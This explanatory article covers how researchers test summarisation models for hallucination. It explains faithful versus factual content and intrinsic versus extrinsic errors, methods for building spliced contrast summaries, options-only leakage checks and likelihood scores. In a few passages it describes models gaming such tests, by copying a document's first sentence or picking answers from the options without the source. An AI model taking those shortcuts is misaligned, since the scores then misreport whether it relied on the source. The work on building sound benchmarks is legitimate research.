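# Testing whether a summarising model invents content by making it choose between correct and spliced summaries

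## What counts as invented content in a summary

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to turn a long document into a short text that keeps its main content. Most such programs today are language models, and their summaries can contain statements the document doesn't support, such as a wrong date or somebody else's job title. Researchers call such content hallucination. One way to measure it is a choice test, in which an experimenter gives a model a document, a correct summary and one or more incorrect summaries, called contrast options, and records which summary the model chooses. An experimenter can make contrast options by splicing, which means taking a correct summary and inserting material from elsewhere in the document, from another document or from a list of facts.

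Before anyone can score such a test, somebody has to decide which summaries are incorrect. The document that the model has to summarise is the source, and it is the only permitted evidence. An invented example gives an idea of the decisions involved. The source is a short news item:

> Belfast's council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road library in March. Councillor Reyes opposed the closure. A new library will open in Dunmore in 2029.

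Four summaries compete:

- Option A: The council will close the Mill Road library in March.
- Option B: The council will close the Mill Road library in 2029.
- Option C: The council will close the Mill Road library in March after flood damage.
- Option D: The council will close the Mill Road library in March. Belfast is the capital of Northern Ireland.

Option A is correct. Option B is a splice from within the source, since 2029 is the year the Dunmore library opens. The flood damage in option C comes from an article about another building, and the extra sentence in option D comes from a list of true facts about cities. Most people would reject B and C at once, but researchers disagree about D.

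### Language models, reference summaries and two news datasets

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the source and the tokens before it:

p(summary | source) = p(token 1 | source) × p(token 2 | source, token 1) × p(token 3 | source, tokens 1 and 2) × …

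In practice, researchers add logarithms, because a product of many numbers below one soon becomes too small to handle. Suppose a model has processed the library story and then the words "The council will close the Mill Road library in", and it gives "March" a probability of 0.6 and "2029" a probability of 0.02. Options A and B are identical up to that point, so A is thirty times as probable as B (leaving the full stop aside). When the model writes its own summary, it generates each token using these same probabilities.

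A model can give a high probability to a summary that the source does not support. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, attributed part of the problem to training. Most summarisers of the time learned by maximising the probability, word by word, of a reference summary, which a person wrote for the document and researchers treat as the model answer. Neither this training nor the usual automatic scores necessarily reward a model for keeping to the source. ROUGE, the most common score, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with the reference. One article in the study was about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and said he had already been elected mayor. It still scored 45.7 on ROUGE's single-word measure,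 compared with 66.7 for a summary of the same article with no such errors.

This research often uses two collections of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail pairs articles with their story highlights, which are several sentences long and close to the article's wording. Idiap, a Swiss research institute that tested a hallucination detector on it, classes it as extractive, meaning that a summariser can do well by copying phrases from the text. XSum, which Maynez and colleagues studied, has 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. It is abstractive, meaning that the summaries use new wording, so copying a sentence from the article does not work. Each summary is the introductory sentence the journalist wrote for the article. It often contains true details that the text below it lacks, which matters a good deal when the summary is used as a correct answer.

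### Faithful and factual, intrinsic and extrinsic

A summary is faithful if a reader can infer every claim in it from the source. A claim is factual if it is true, whether or not the source contains it. In summarisation, hallucination is content that the source does not support, even if that content is true.

Maynez and colleagues call a summary hallucinated if it contains any span of words, even a single word, that the document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations. Quality is irrelevant, so a dull summary that misses the point of the article can be perfectly faithful.

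They then divided hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination uses material from the source but contradicts or garbles it. In the Goldsmith case, one system wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but nothing in it indicates that he is a former mayor. An extrinsic hallucination is content that the source neither states nor implies, like the first name "Nigel", which isn't in the article.

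Applied to the library story, and assuming that the news item is accurate and that the flood happened somewhere else, the definitions give this:

| Option | Does the source support all of it? | Is the doubtful part true? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Nothing is doubtful | Faithful |
| B: closes in 2029 | No, the source contradicts it | No | Intrinsic hallucination |
| C: after flood damage | No, the source gives no cause | No | Extrinsic hallucination |
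| D: capital of Northern Ireland | No, the source is silent | Yes | Extrinsic hallucination, factual |

A reader can prove from the news item alone that B is wrong, but can show only that C is unsupported, because a flood at Mill Road would be consistent with every sentence of the source. An extrinsic statement can therefore be true, and option D is an example of one that is true but unfaithful. Similarly, the Goldsmith article never gave the year of the mayoral election, but both the journalist's reference summary and one of the models correctly gave it as 2016.

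Intrinsic hallucinations can also be true. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States without connecting them. A journalist who writes "President Obama" connects the two correctly, but the source does not support the connection. In the library story, the equivalent would be "The Dunmore library will replace Mill Road". The source mentions both libraries, but the replacement is a guess, perhaps a good one.

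Correcting one kind of hallucination can easily produce the other by accident. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a method that replaces names and numbers that have no basis in the source with ones the source contains. When the method chose the wrong replacement, it turned an extrinsic hallucination into an intrinsic one. Some invented names had no correct replacement in the source, so no swap could fix them.

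To find out how common each kind was, Maynez and colleagues took 500 XSum articles and, for each, the summaries of four systems and the journalist's own. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in every summary, and a hallucination counted only where all three had marked at least one word in common. Between 73% and 79% of the system summaries contained one, but those systems date from 2020 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date. Of the human references, 76.9% contained hallucinations, and this figure still applies because the dataset has not changed. Nearly all of those were extrinsic (73.1% of references, against 7.4% with an intrinsic hallucination), as one would expect of sentences that introduce an article. An experimenter who uses XSum references as the correct options will therefore usually be offering something like option D as the right answer.

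### Inferences, missing facts and mistaken sources

The exemption for inferences is the hardest part of the definition to apply. *Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, the 2021 paper on swapping names, reports a summary that put the number of fugitives in a news story at three. The article never gave a number in any form, but a reader could work out that three fugitives were involved. A check that looks for each word of the summary in the source would wrongly flag "three" as invented.

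The library story allows a range of such claims. "Reyes was on the losing side" follows from the source, since Reyes opposed the closure and the council voted for it. "Reyes voted against the closure" almost follows, though a councillor can oppose a plan and miss the vote. "Reyes fears for local children" does not follow at all. Even the first claim requires a little outside knowledge, that the larger side wins a council vote. Inference and added background knowledge therefore differ by degree, according to how general the outside knowledge is. Everyone who can read the item knows how votes work, but a reader has to have learned separately that Belfast is a capital. It is sensible to keep borderline claims such as Reyes's vote out of the options in a choice test, because the experimenter would learn very little from a wrong answer.

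Whether a claim has support also depends on exactly which text the model received. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) studies summaries of conversations between patients and clinicians, where hallucinations are rare and random enough to be hard to study. It creates one of its two datasets by systematically removing facts from the conversation, so that content in the summary loses its support. Deleting "in March" from the news item in the library story would likewise make option A an extrinsic hallucination, even though its wording would be unchanged and it would still be just as true.

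A source can also be wrong. Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, illustrate this with a news passage about the singer Taylor Swift that gives the title of an album as "1988 (Taylor's Version)". The real title has 1989. Four summaries of the passage fill all four combinations of faithful and factual:

| | Factual | Not factual |
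|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Mentions the album without its title | Repeats "1988" |
| Not faithful | Corrects the title to "1989" | Has Swift's boyfriend, an NFL player, on a college team |

When a source says 1988 and the true year is 1989, a choice test of faithfulness has to count "1988" as correct and "1989" as a mistake, although most readers would be grateful for the correction. If the model were allowed to depart from the source whenever its training data differed from it, nobody could tell a correction from an invention without checking each one against other sources. For this reason, some experimenters write sources that conflict with common knowledge, to see which of the two a model follows.

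The misprint also exposes a weakness in how Maynez and colleagues judged truth. Their annotators could consult Wikipedia and Google, but were told to mark a summary as not factual if it contradicted the document. Under that rule, "1989" would count as both unfaithful and false. The rule makes the document an authority on the world, which does little harm when the document is accurate, as BBC articles mostly are.

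Outside research papers, people use "hallucination" more loosely. A post on software developer Simon Willison's blog objects to applying the word to every mistake a model makes, including answers that were wrong because they accurately summarised online misinformation. The post also quotes a complaint that people now apply the term to any imperfect summary, when it used to mean claims with no basis in any known material. In that older sense, option C is a hallucination and option B is only an error. Research on summarisation generally counts both, and a choice test without B would miss cases where a model takes correct facts from the source and attaches them to the wrong things.

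### Whether a true addition is an error

Maynez and colleagues observed in 2020 that researchers had no consensus on whether summaries should contain no hallucination at all or could include true additions. They considered a hallucination acceptable if it improves the summary and is factual given the document and relevant background knowledge. They reasoned that people draw on their own knowledge when they summarise. A good sports report relies on an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience relies on a sense of what that audience needs. The habits of BBC journalists support this view, and option D supports it slightly, since a reader in Brazil may find it useful to know where Belfast is.

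They still call option D a hallucination. The two camps can agree on that label but disagree about whether a hallucination is a fault.

The argument against tolerating correct additions is that people read a summary as a report of what is in the source, and they cannot tell which parts were added. This hardly matters in the Belfast example. But suppose a model summarises a medical consultation and adds a correct warning that the clinician never gave about a drug's side effects. The summary now misreports the consultation, and the next doctor to read it will believe that the patient has heard the warning.

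In the 2020 study, more than 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, so accepting the factual ones made few additional summaries acceptable. For the best system, the share of acceptable summaries rose from 26.9% to 34.7%, and the other three systems gained less. This argument against accepting true additions has probably weakened since, because current models contain far more knowledge about the world and a larger share of what they add is likely to be right. The argument that additions mislead readers seems stronger, because it does not depend on the model's accuracy.

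Strictness also has a practical advantage in a test. A scorer needs only the news item to decide that option D is unfaithful, but would need to consult an atlas and judge who the summary is for before accepting it as an addition. It makes sense to count true additions as hallucinations but report them separately, because a model that fails only on options like D adds things it should have left out, while one that fails on B has misread the document, which is usually worse. Published figures cannot always be separated this way. Qi and colleagues note that annotators for some of the early news summary datasets checked summaries only against the source, while others also checked them against the world, so hallucination rates from two of these datasets may not measure the same thing.

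### Why summarisation suits the test

Open-ended writing, such as continuing a story, has no fixed body of evidence, and Maynez and colleagues even argue that the task requires a model to hallucinate. Questions that a model must answer from memory do have right answers, but a wrong answer may mean only that the training data lacked the fact.

In summarisation, all the evidence is in the prompt, the text that the model receives. Three sentences about a library contain everything needed to reject options B, C and D, so a model that chooses one of them did not do so for lack of information. This also makes the experimenter's job easier. Qi and colleagues point out that checking a text against a given source is a task of limited scope, whereas checking it against the world requires a store of general knowledge that is hard to collect and encode. An experimenter who changes "March" to "2029" in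 a correct summary knows that the result is wrong without needing an annotator to confirm it.

A choice test also removes an easy way for a model to score well. Maynez and colleagues warn that a faithfulness measure used alone invites gaming, because the first sentence of any document always follows from the document. A model that always copied that sentence would never hallucinate, but it would hardly be summarising. In a choice test, someone else has written the summaries, and being cautious or bland doesn't improve a model's score if the options differ only in the spliced material.

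The set-up cannot guarantee that the model's choice depends on the evidence. For example, if option D ended with the claim that Belfast is the capital of France, a model could reject it without having seen the news item.

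## How correct and spliced summaries are made

How the experimenter makes the options largely determines whether a model needs the source to choose well. "Spliced summary" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term. Researchers refer to entity swaps, perturbations, edits or injected facts, depending on what they did to the correct summary. Several teams devised their methods to train hallucination detectors, not to test summarisers. This matters because wrong labels make a test's scores wrong, whereas a detector can still learn from data that contains some.

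### The correct option

Maynez and colleagues found that about three quarters of XSum's reference summaries contain something the article does not support, so they are unreliable as the correct option, even though they are the obvious candidates. For example, the reference for the library story might read "Belfast's council will close the Mill Road library, built in 1911, in March", when the article does not give the building date. If the experimenter replaces "March" with "2029", the test compares a summary that has one unsupported detail with a summary that has two. If the contrast option comes from somewhere else and lacks the 1911 detail, a strictly faithful model may have good reason to reject the option marked as correct.

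Someone therefore has to check each reference summary against its source and remove any unsupported details, changing as little as possible. For example, deleting "built in 1911" leaves the rest of the journalist's sentence intact. If the experimenter wrote a new summary instead, its style would differ from that of any spliced summary made from the original.

Human annotators sometimes miss inconsistencies between a summary and its source. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *SUMMEDITS*, examined AggreFact, an existing collection of news summaries with human labels. The language model GPT-4 judged 101 of the summaries inconsistent with their articles, though people had labelled them consistent. An annotator checked GPT-4's explanations and found 80 of them correct or partly correct, so at least 6% of the labels in the collection were wrong. Laban and colleagues attribute the errors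 to the difficulty of the work, since an annotator has to read a whole document closely to judge one summary.

The SummEdits benchmark started from a summary of each document. Summaries with a factual error or a flaw in their language were discarded, which left 58%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the summaries in five of the ten subject areas, and 17.8% of those were inconsistent with the document. Newer models probably do better, but a model-written summary still needs the same check as one written by a journalist.

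### Swapping names and numbers by rule

The simplest way to make an incorrect option is to alter a correct sentence with a rule. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues used such rules to train a detector called FactCC in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019). They had found that most mistakes made by the summarisers of the time involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns.

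Their program takes a random sentence from a news article. Software that recognises names and figures lists those in the sentence and in the article, and sorts them into two groups: names of people, places and institutions in one, dates and other numbers in the other. The program then replaces one item in the sentence with a different item from the same group. It can also exchange a pronoun for another of the same grammatical kind, or add or remove "not" after an auxiliary verb such as "will". FactCC alters sentences copied from the article, but the same rules work on a summary. Option A of the library story, "The council will close the Mill Road library in March", gives these results:

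| Rule | Altered summary |
|---|---|
| Name swap | The council will close the Dunmore library in March. |
| Number swap | The council will close the Mill Road library in 2029. |
| Negation | The council will not close the Mill Road library in March. |

The number swap is option B. Option A has no pronoun, so the pronoun rule has nothing to work on.

Rules like these take very little computation, and the experimenter knows exactly which word is wrong. But they don't account for meaning. People and places share a group, so the program could also produce "the Reyes library". One published example turns "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which readers can tell is wrong without seeing the article.

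The rules also differ in how hard their errors are to spot. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the SummEdits paper, tested 17 language models on 25 FactCC examples of each kind. Averaged over models and prompts, the models caught 56% of the negations, 49% of the number swaps, 45% of the date swaps, 44% of the name swaps and 39% of the pronoun swaps. Those models are old, so the order is more informative than the percentages. A single score for a mixture of swaps depends partly on the proportion of each kind.

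### Letting a model fill in the blanks

A language model can write an error that fits its sentence better than a random swap does. In *FALSESUM*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained one to reassemble fragments of an article incorrectly. Software first breaks the article and its reference summary into predicates (what happened) and arguments (who was involved, where or when). It shuffles these fragments into two lists and blanks out some of those in the summary.

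During training, the lists include the fragments that belong in the blanks, and the model learns to restore the original summary. To produce errors, the program removes those fragments from the lists, so the model has to use others. A code word in the input, "intrinsic" or "extrinsic", controls the kind of error. For extrinsic errors, the correct fragments are missing during training too, and the model learns to fill the blanks with material that is on neither list.

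In the library story, the program might reduce option A to "[blank] [blank] the Mill Road library in March" and offer the fragments "oppose", "open", "Councillor Reyes" and "in Dunmore". The model could then write "Councillor Reyes will open the Mill Road library in March", which is an intrinsic hallucination. With the extrinsic code, it might write that the council will repaint the library. Both sentences are grammatical because the model also learns to put each verb in the right form.

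A weakness of this method is that some of the altered summaries are still faithful to the article. Utama and colleagues checked 200 of them by hand and found that 86% of the intrinsic kind and 81% of the extrinsic kind were inconsistent with the article. In the other cases, the model had picked a fragment that meant much the same as the original or had guessed the missing words correctly. They argue that a detector can still learn from such data. In a test with two options, however, a perfect model would have to guess whenever both were faithful, and would score only 90% to 93%. The labels for the kind of error were even less reliable, as only 65% of the summaries meant to have extrinsic errors had them.

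*Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2022) describes MFMA, a method that blanks out some of the names and noun phrases in both the article and the reference summary, then trains a model to restore the summary from what remains. When a new article has enough blanks, the model cannot recover the original and fills the gaps with something plausible.

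One of their articles is about Guus Hiddink, who at the time was coaching both Russia and Chelsea. A model that filled the blanks without any article called Hiddink the President of Russia and one of the world's most respected politicians. With the partly hidden article, the model wrote about football, including successful spells at Chelsea and Real Madrid. In the library story, MFMA might turn "The council will close [blank] in [blank]" into "The council will close the swimming pool in January", or into "The council will close the library in March", which is correct.

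How often that happens depends on how much of the article the program hides. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the reference summary of a report on a tropical storm forecasts little change in strength. With 40% of the article's names and noun phrases hidden, the new summary was almost identical to the reference. With 80% hidden, it forecast a significant increase in strength. With all of them hidden, it strayed from the article and reported a hurricane watch for the East Coast. Lee and colleagues describe a trade-off between making sure the summary is wrong and keeping it on the subject. Their best detector came from hiding 60% of the names and noun phrases in the article and 80% of those in the summary.

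They also assumed that reference summaries are consistent with their articles, which is fairly safe for CNN/DailyMail, the collection they used, but not for XSum.

### Editing a checked summary

SummEdits instead has a person check every altered summary. An annotator first approves a correct summary, as described above. GPT-3.5-turbo then produces around 30 slightly edited versions of it, only some of which change its meaning. The same annotator labels each version as consistent, inconsistent or borderline, and Laban and colleagues discard the borderline ones. The annotator has already read the document, so they only have to judge the few words that changed.

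For option A, the model might replace "close" with "shut", which is consistent, or with "reopen", which isn't. "The council wants to close the Mill Road library in March" would be a reasonable borderline case, because a vote to close the library suggests that the council wants to, but the sentence doesn't say whether it has decided to. In a real example, from a summary of a machine learning paper, the model changed "limited" training data to "abundant".

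More than one annotator labelled 1,419 of the 6,348 edited summaries. Their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when annotators always agree. It averaged 0.82 with all three labels and 0.92 without the borderline cases, which made up about 6% of the edits. The annotation cost about $3,000, or $300 for each subject area. Laban and colleagues estimate that labelling a similar area from scratch, with half an hour of reading for every summary, would cost $6,000.

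Some edits preserve the meaning, so an experimenter can pair a consistent edit with an inconsistent one, and the same model will have altered both options. The edits are also similar in size. Both kinds insert an average of 3.6 words, while consistent edits delete 3.7 and inconsistent edits delete 3.4. A model therefore can't find the wrong summary by counting words, although it may still recognise implausible wording.

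SummEdits shows a model one summary at a time and asks whether it is consistent, rather than making it choose between summaries. The score is the average of the model's accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4 scored 82.4%, GPT-3.5-turbo 71.3% and human annotators 90.9%. GPT-4 did best on added negations (92.7%) and invented facts (87.0%), and worst on changed names or phrases (82.2%) and on words replaced by their opposites (81.3%). These results are from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models, but they show how much scores depend on the way errors are made. SummaC, a specialised detector, scored 96.8% on the hand-picked FactCC sentences and 58.8% on SummEdits.

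In another run, Laban and colleagues added the approved summary to the end of the document, and GPT-4's score rose to 88.9%, so part of the difficulty is finding the edited words. A model choosing between two nearly identical summaries gets some of the same help, because comparing them shows where to look but not which version is right.

GPT-3.5-turbo made all the edits because, in early trials, many other models rewrote the whole summary when asked for a small edit. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that this choice could favour models similar to GPT-3.5-turbo.

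### Collecting errors from real summarisers

An experimenter can also run existing summarisers and collect their mistakes. Kryściński and colleagues trained FactCC on artificial errors but tested it on sentences from ten summarisation systems. They labelled these sentences themselves after crowd workers proved too unreliable. One article was about the mother of a quadriplegic man who, police said, was left in the woods for days. A summariser attributed the mother's name and age to her son. A similar error in the library story would be "Councillor Reyes, who will open a new library in Dunmore, opposed the closure".

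Errors that a summariser actually made are realistic by definition, but a person has to find them, which takes time, and a single sentence may contain two errors and be oddly written as well. If the correct option is a journalist's sentence, a model could choose it just because it is better written. The experimenter can avoid this by correcting the summariser's sentence and using the corrected version as the right answer.

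### Copied sentences that mislead

A summary can be wrong even when every sentence in it comes word for word from the source. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, asked annotators to examine 1,600 summaries by 16 systems that only copy sentences or parts of sentences. In one article, an Indian army team planned to clean up Mount Everest because climbers leave thousands of pounds of rubbish there. A system copied the opening sentence, about how most climbers fail to reach the top, left out the part about rubbish, and continued with the sentence beginning "That's why". The summary therefore gives the climbers' failure as the reason for the clean-up.

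Zhang and colleagues distinguish five problems:

| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "it" or "that" points to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Such a word points to nothing, or to several things | 15.4% |
| A connection between two statements is false | 1.1% |
| A connecting word such as "but" lacks the statement it needs | 10.7% |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |

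At least one problem appeared in 30.3% of the summaries. Under the strict definition of faithfulness, only wrong references and false connections count as unfaithful, and these affect at most 5% of the summaries. The other problems confuse the reader or give a skewed impression, but the source still supports what the summary states.

Suppose the library story ended with the sentence "It will have a children's room", meaning the new library in Dunmore. An experimenter could make a contrast option by copying the story's first sentence and putting this one directly after it. The children's room would then seem to belong to Mill Road, which is about to close. Both sentences are grammatical and copied from the story, so a model that only checks whether the summary's words appear in the source would accept the splice. The experimenter has to choose cases where the false reading is the only natural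 one. "Councillor Reyes opposed the closure", copied alone, would make a poor wrong answer because it is vague.

### What makes a contrast option valid

A good contrast option meets four conditions:

- It is certainly wrong, so that no careful reader of the source would defend it.
- It differs from the correct option in one respect, which the experimenter knows.
- It is as fluent as the correct option and about as long.
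- It resembles mistakes that models make.

Option B meets all four requirements. Option C, which mentions flood damage, is three words longer than option A, but the experimenter can lengthen the correct option to match: "The council will close the Mill Road library in March after Tuesday's vote". Option D is wrong only if true additions count as errors, so the instructions to the model should say that they do. The correct option paired with D also needs a second sentence, perhaps the one about Reyes.

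Extra errors make an option easier to reject. In SummEdits, the models' average score rose from 59.2% on summaries with one type of edit to 74.1% on those with four. If an option has a wrong date, a wrong place and an invented cause, a model may reject it because of any one of them, and the experimenter won't know which.

It is harder to make incorrect summaries that are both realistic and certain to be wrong, as MFMA's trade-off shows. The more natural a change looks, the more likely it is to be a paraphrase or a fair inference rather than an error. Human checking, as in SummEdits, is the most dependable solution so far, and it is affordable if the edits are small.

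### Whether artificial errors resemble real ones

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) object that artificial errors are distributed differently from those of real summarisers. They sorted both kinds of error by grammatical role (a name or number, an event, another noun phrase) and by whether the error was intrinsic or extrinsic. A summariser trained on XSum invented a lot, and 60% of its errors were extrinsic. Summarisers trained on CNN/DailyMail made fewer errors, most of them intrinsic ones about events, which arose when a system shortened a sentence or merged two. One such summary described two boys as being in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. FactCC's swaps produce hardly any errors about events, apart from those caused by a changed pronoun.

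Goyal and Durrett then trained detectors on artificial errors. The detectors scored over 90% on new artificial errors, about 75% on real errors from CNN/DailyMail systems, and between 51% and 54% on real errors from XSum systems, where guessing would score 50%. When trained instead on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries, the best detector scored 78.7% on XSum but no more than 55.9% on CNN/DailyMail, so real errors from one dataset do not represent those from another either.

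This is strong evidence about training detectors. For a choice test, it means the score doesn't estimate how often a model hallucinates in practice, because a model could reject every swapped date and still merge two sentences badly.

Testing with controlled edits addresses a narrower question than testing with real errors, but gives a clearer result. If two summaries differ only in a date, the date must be responsible for any preference the model shows between them. An experimenter can make a hundred such pairs for dates and a hundred for names, then compare the results. Real errors rarely come in matched sets. Collections of them also go out of date. The summarisers in Goyal and Durrett's study are from 2020 or earlier, and current models may make quite different mistakes.

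The gap between artificial and real errors can also be narrowed. Utama and colleagues trained one detector on Falsesum's reassembled summaries and another on FactCC's swaps, both sets made from CNN/DailyMail, and tested them on four collections of real summaries. The Falsesum detector averaged 74.2% and the FactCC detector 69.0%. It seems sensible to use controlled edits to find which errors a model overlooks, and a smaller set of recent real errors to check whether the findings carry over.

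### Seams

A splice can leave a seam, a trace that gives away the altered option to someone who has not read the source. Awkward grammar is the most obvious kind. The library story says that the council voted on Tuesday, and since FactCC's rules group all dates and numbers together, they could turn this into "voted on 2029". Another seam is a clash of topic, as when the article about a football coach yields a summary about a president. Length can also give an option away if the experimenter always adds words to the incorrect options and never to the correct one.

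Some clues to the correct answer appear only when the options are shown together. Options B, C and D are all altered copies of option A. "March" appears in three of the four summaries, and C and D repeat all of A's wording and then add to it. A model could find the correct option by choosing the one that has most in common with the others, without using any information about what happened to the library. Offering only two options at a time removes this clue.

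Differences in authorship can also reveal which summary is correct. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested models on three multiple-choice benchmarks with the questions removed. Models scored highest on HellaSwag, reaching 58.5% where chance is 25%. It was the only one of the three in which people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the incorrect ones. They advise using the same process to write both. For summaries, this could mean having one model paraphrase every option, then checking that the meaning hasn't changed.

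### The options-only check

An experimenter can look for seams with an options-only check, in which a classifier or language model tries to pick out the correct summaries without seeing the source. If it does clearly better than chance, it may be detecting seams or using knowledge of the world. Separating the two requires further tests.

Utama and colleagues ran such a check on three sets of artificial errors. The third set, DocNLI, includes news summaries in which a language model has replaced words or sentences. They trained each classifier on examples from the set in question, without the articles. The figures are percentages of correct labels:

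| Classifier | FactCC | DocNLI | Falsesum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the commoner label | 50.8 | 53.6 | 50.0 |
| Uses the words but ignores their order | 60.4 | 70.4 | 56.1 |
| RoBERTa, a small language model | 82.2 | 78.5 | 69.4 |

A score of 80% is therefore unimpressive in a paper that used FactCC's sentences as options. Falsesum's summaries are more natural, but they still allow a score 19 points above chance.

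A modern language model needs no special training to answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. In the 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues gave four models a few worked examples and then only the answer options. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models beat the strategy of always choosing the most common answer letter. To check whether the models had memorised the test, the researchers left the question in but made all the options identical or blank, so that only a model that remembered the answer could succeed. Scores were then close to the baseline, so memorisation did not explain the result. Judging each option separately did not fully explain it either, so the models were apparently comparing options with one another. They could sometimes also infer the missing question.

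Newer models can also answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models this way on three benchmarks, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a set of school science questions. One question asked which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and a model that could not see the question chose "car engine" because the other options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the correct answer to "gas stove", the model no longer chose correctly.

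They argue that answering correctly without seeing the question is not always a flaw, because the models often recalled facts, ruled out false statements or reconstructed the question in their written reasoning, and an exam might well be meant to measure those skills. This defence is much weaker for summaries. Using knowledge in an unexpected way still has some value in a science exam, which tests knowledge, but a faithfulness test measures whether the model relies on the source. If a model prefers "March" to "2029" because it correctly guesses that councils announce closures a few months ahead, its choice is not evidence of faithfulness.

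The written reasoning can still help an experimenter find the clue. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, includes a prompt that instructs a model to answer using only the options, by any strategy, explain how it chose, and guess the missing question. For summaries, the model could guess the missing document instead.

Deleting the items that one model can answer from the options alone may leave items that another model can still answer that way. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested this approach on 11,990 four-option questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each item's options without the question eight times, in random orders, and Ovcharov dropped every item that it answered correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance,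 but GPT-5.6, which was not used in the selection, still answered 51.5% correctly without the questions. Rewriting the incorrect options also failed. It lowered the score to 16.8%, and a score that far below chance means the options still give information about the answer, because a model can score higher by avoiding the option that looks right.

Some apparent leaks came only from a model's habit of choosing the same letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions because it answered "A" to 92% of the items, and "A" was the correct answer most often. To cancel out this habit, Ovcharov put the correct option in each position in turn and averaged the results. Of the eighteen models tested this way, four, including GPT-5.6, still scored well above chance.

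Ovcharov also tested a legal benchmark whose options did not leak the answer. They were references such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the question. A summary is always a complete statement, so a model can judge its plausibility. A choice test that passed its options-only check in 2024 therefore needs a new check whenever someone uses it on a stronger model.

A better remedy is to design the test so that a model cannot work out the answer from the options alone. Balepur and colleagues recommended this in 2024, pointing to the Winograd format, in which two nearly identical questions have opposite answers. For the library story, the experimenter would write a second news item in which Mill Road closes in 2029 and the Dunmore library opens in March. Option A is correct for the original item and option B for the new one. A model that prefers "March" because it sounds more likely gets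 one right and one wrong, so choosing this way without using the source scores exactly 50%. The experimenter has to write or alter a source for every pair, which is easy with three invented sentences but much harder with a long article that mentions the date in several places.

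## How a model's preference is scored

An experimenter can determine which summary the model prefers in two ways. In likelihood scoring, the experimenter computes a score for each summary from the probabilities the model gives to the summary's tokens, and takes the one with the highest score as the model's choice. In prompted choice, the experimenter shows the model all the options and asks it to name the correct one. The same model can do well by one method and badly by the other.

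### Four likelihood scores

Let d be the source, s a summary and T the number of tokens in the summary. P(s | d) is the probability of the summary given the source, as before, and P(s) is its probability without the source. Logarithms here are natural ones. Four scores are common:

- Log-probability: log P(s | d)
- Log-probability per token: log P(s | d) ÷ T
- Pointwise mutual information (PMI): log P(s | d) − log P(s)
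- PMI per token: (log P(s | d) − log P(s)) ÷ T

Plain log-probability usually favours short summaries, because each extra token lowers the score even if the source supports every word. Dividing by the number of tokens, T, removes most of this bias.

Both of these scores are still higher for summaries that are likely in any context. A sentence made of stock phrases can score higher than one with unusual names, whatever the source contains. PMI corrects for this by subtracting the summary's log-probability without the source from its log-probability with the source. But PMI is a sum over tokens, so it tends to be larger for longer summaries with more supported details. PMI per token divides by the number of tokens to correct for length as well.

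Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, use PMI per token as the main score in FIB, a benchmark that pairs correct news summaries with incorrect ones. Their printed formula has the logarithm outside the sum, so that it adds up the token probabilities and then takes the logarithm of the total. This is probably a misprint, since their text describes an average over tokens. The correct form takes the logarithms first:

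PMI per token = (1/T) × Σ [log P(token | source, earlier tokens) − log P(token | earlier tokens)]

If a summary has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the sum of their logarithms is −7.0, which reflects how unlikely the second token is. The logarithm of the sum of the probabilities is −0.1, which hardly reflects it.

This example uses invented numbers to compare the four scores. Its three options are a correct summary, a short splice, and a misleading passage copied word for word from the source, like the sentence about the children's room in the library story.

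| | Correct summary | Short splice | Copied passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Log-probability without the source | −42 | −24 | −80 |
| Log-probability with the source | −18 | −16 | −10 |
| Log-probability per token | −1.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| PMI | 24 | 8 | 70 |
| PMI per token | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The splice's plain log-probability is 2 higher than the correct summary's, which makes the splice about seven times as probable. This is only because the splice is four tokens shorter, and the correct summary does better on the other three scores.

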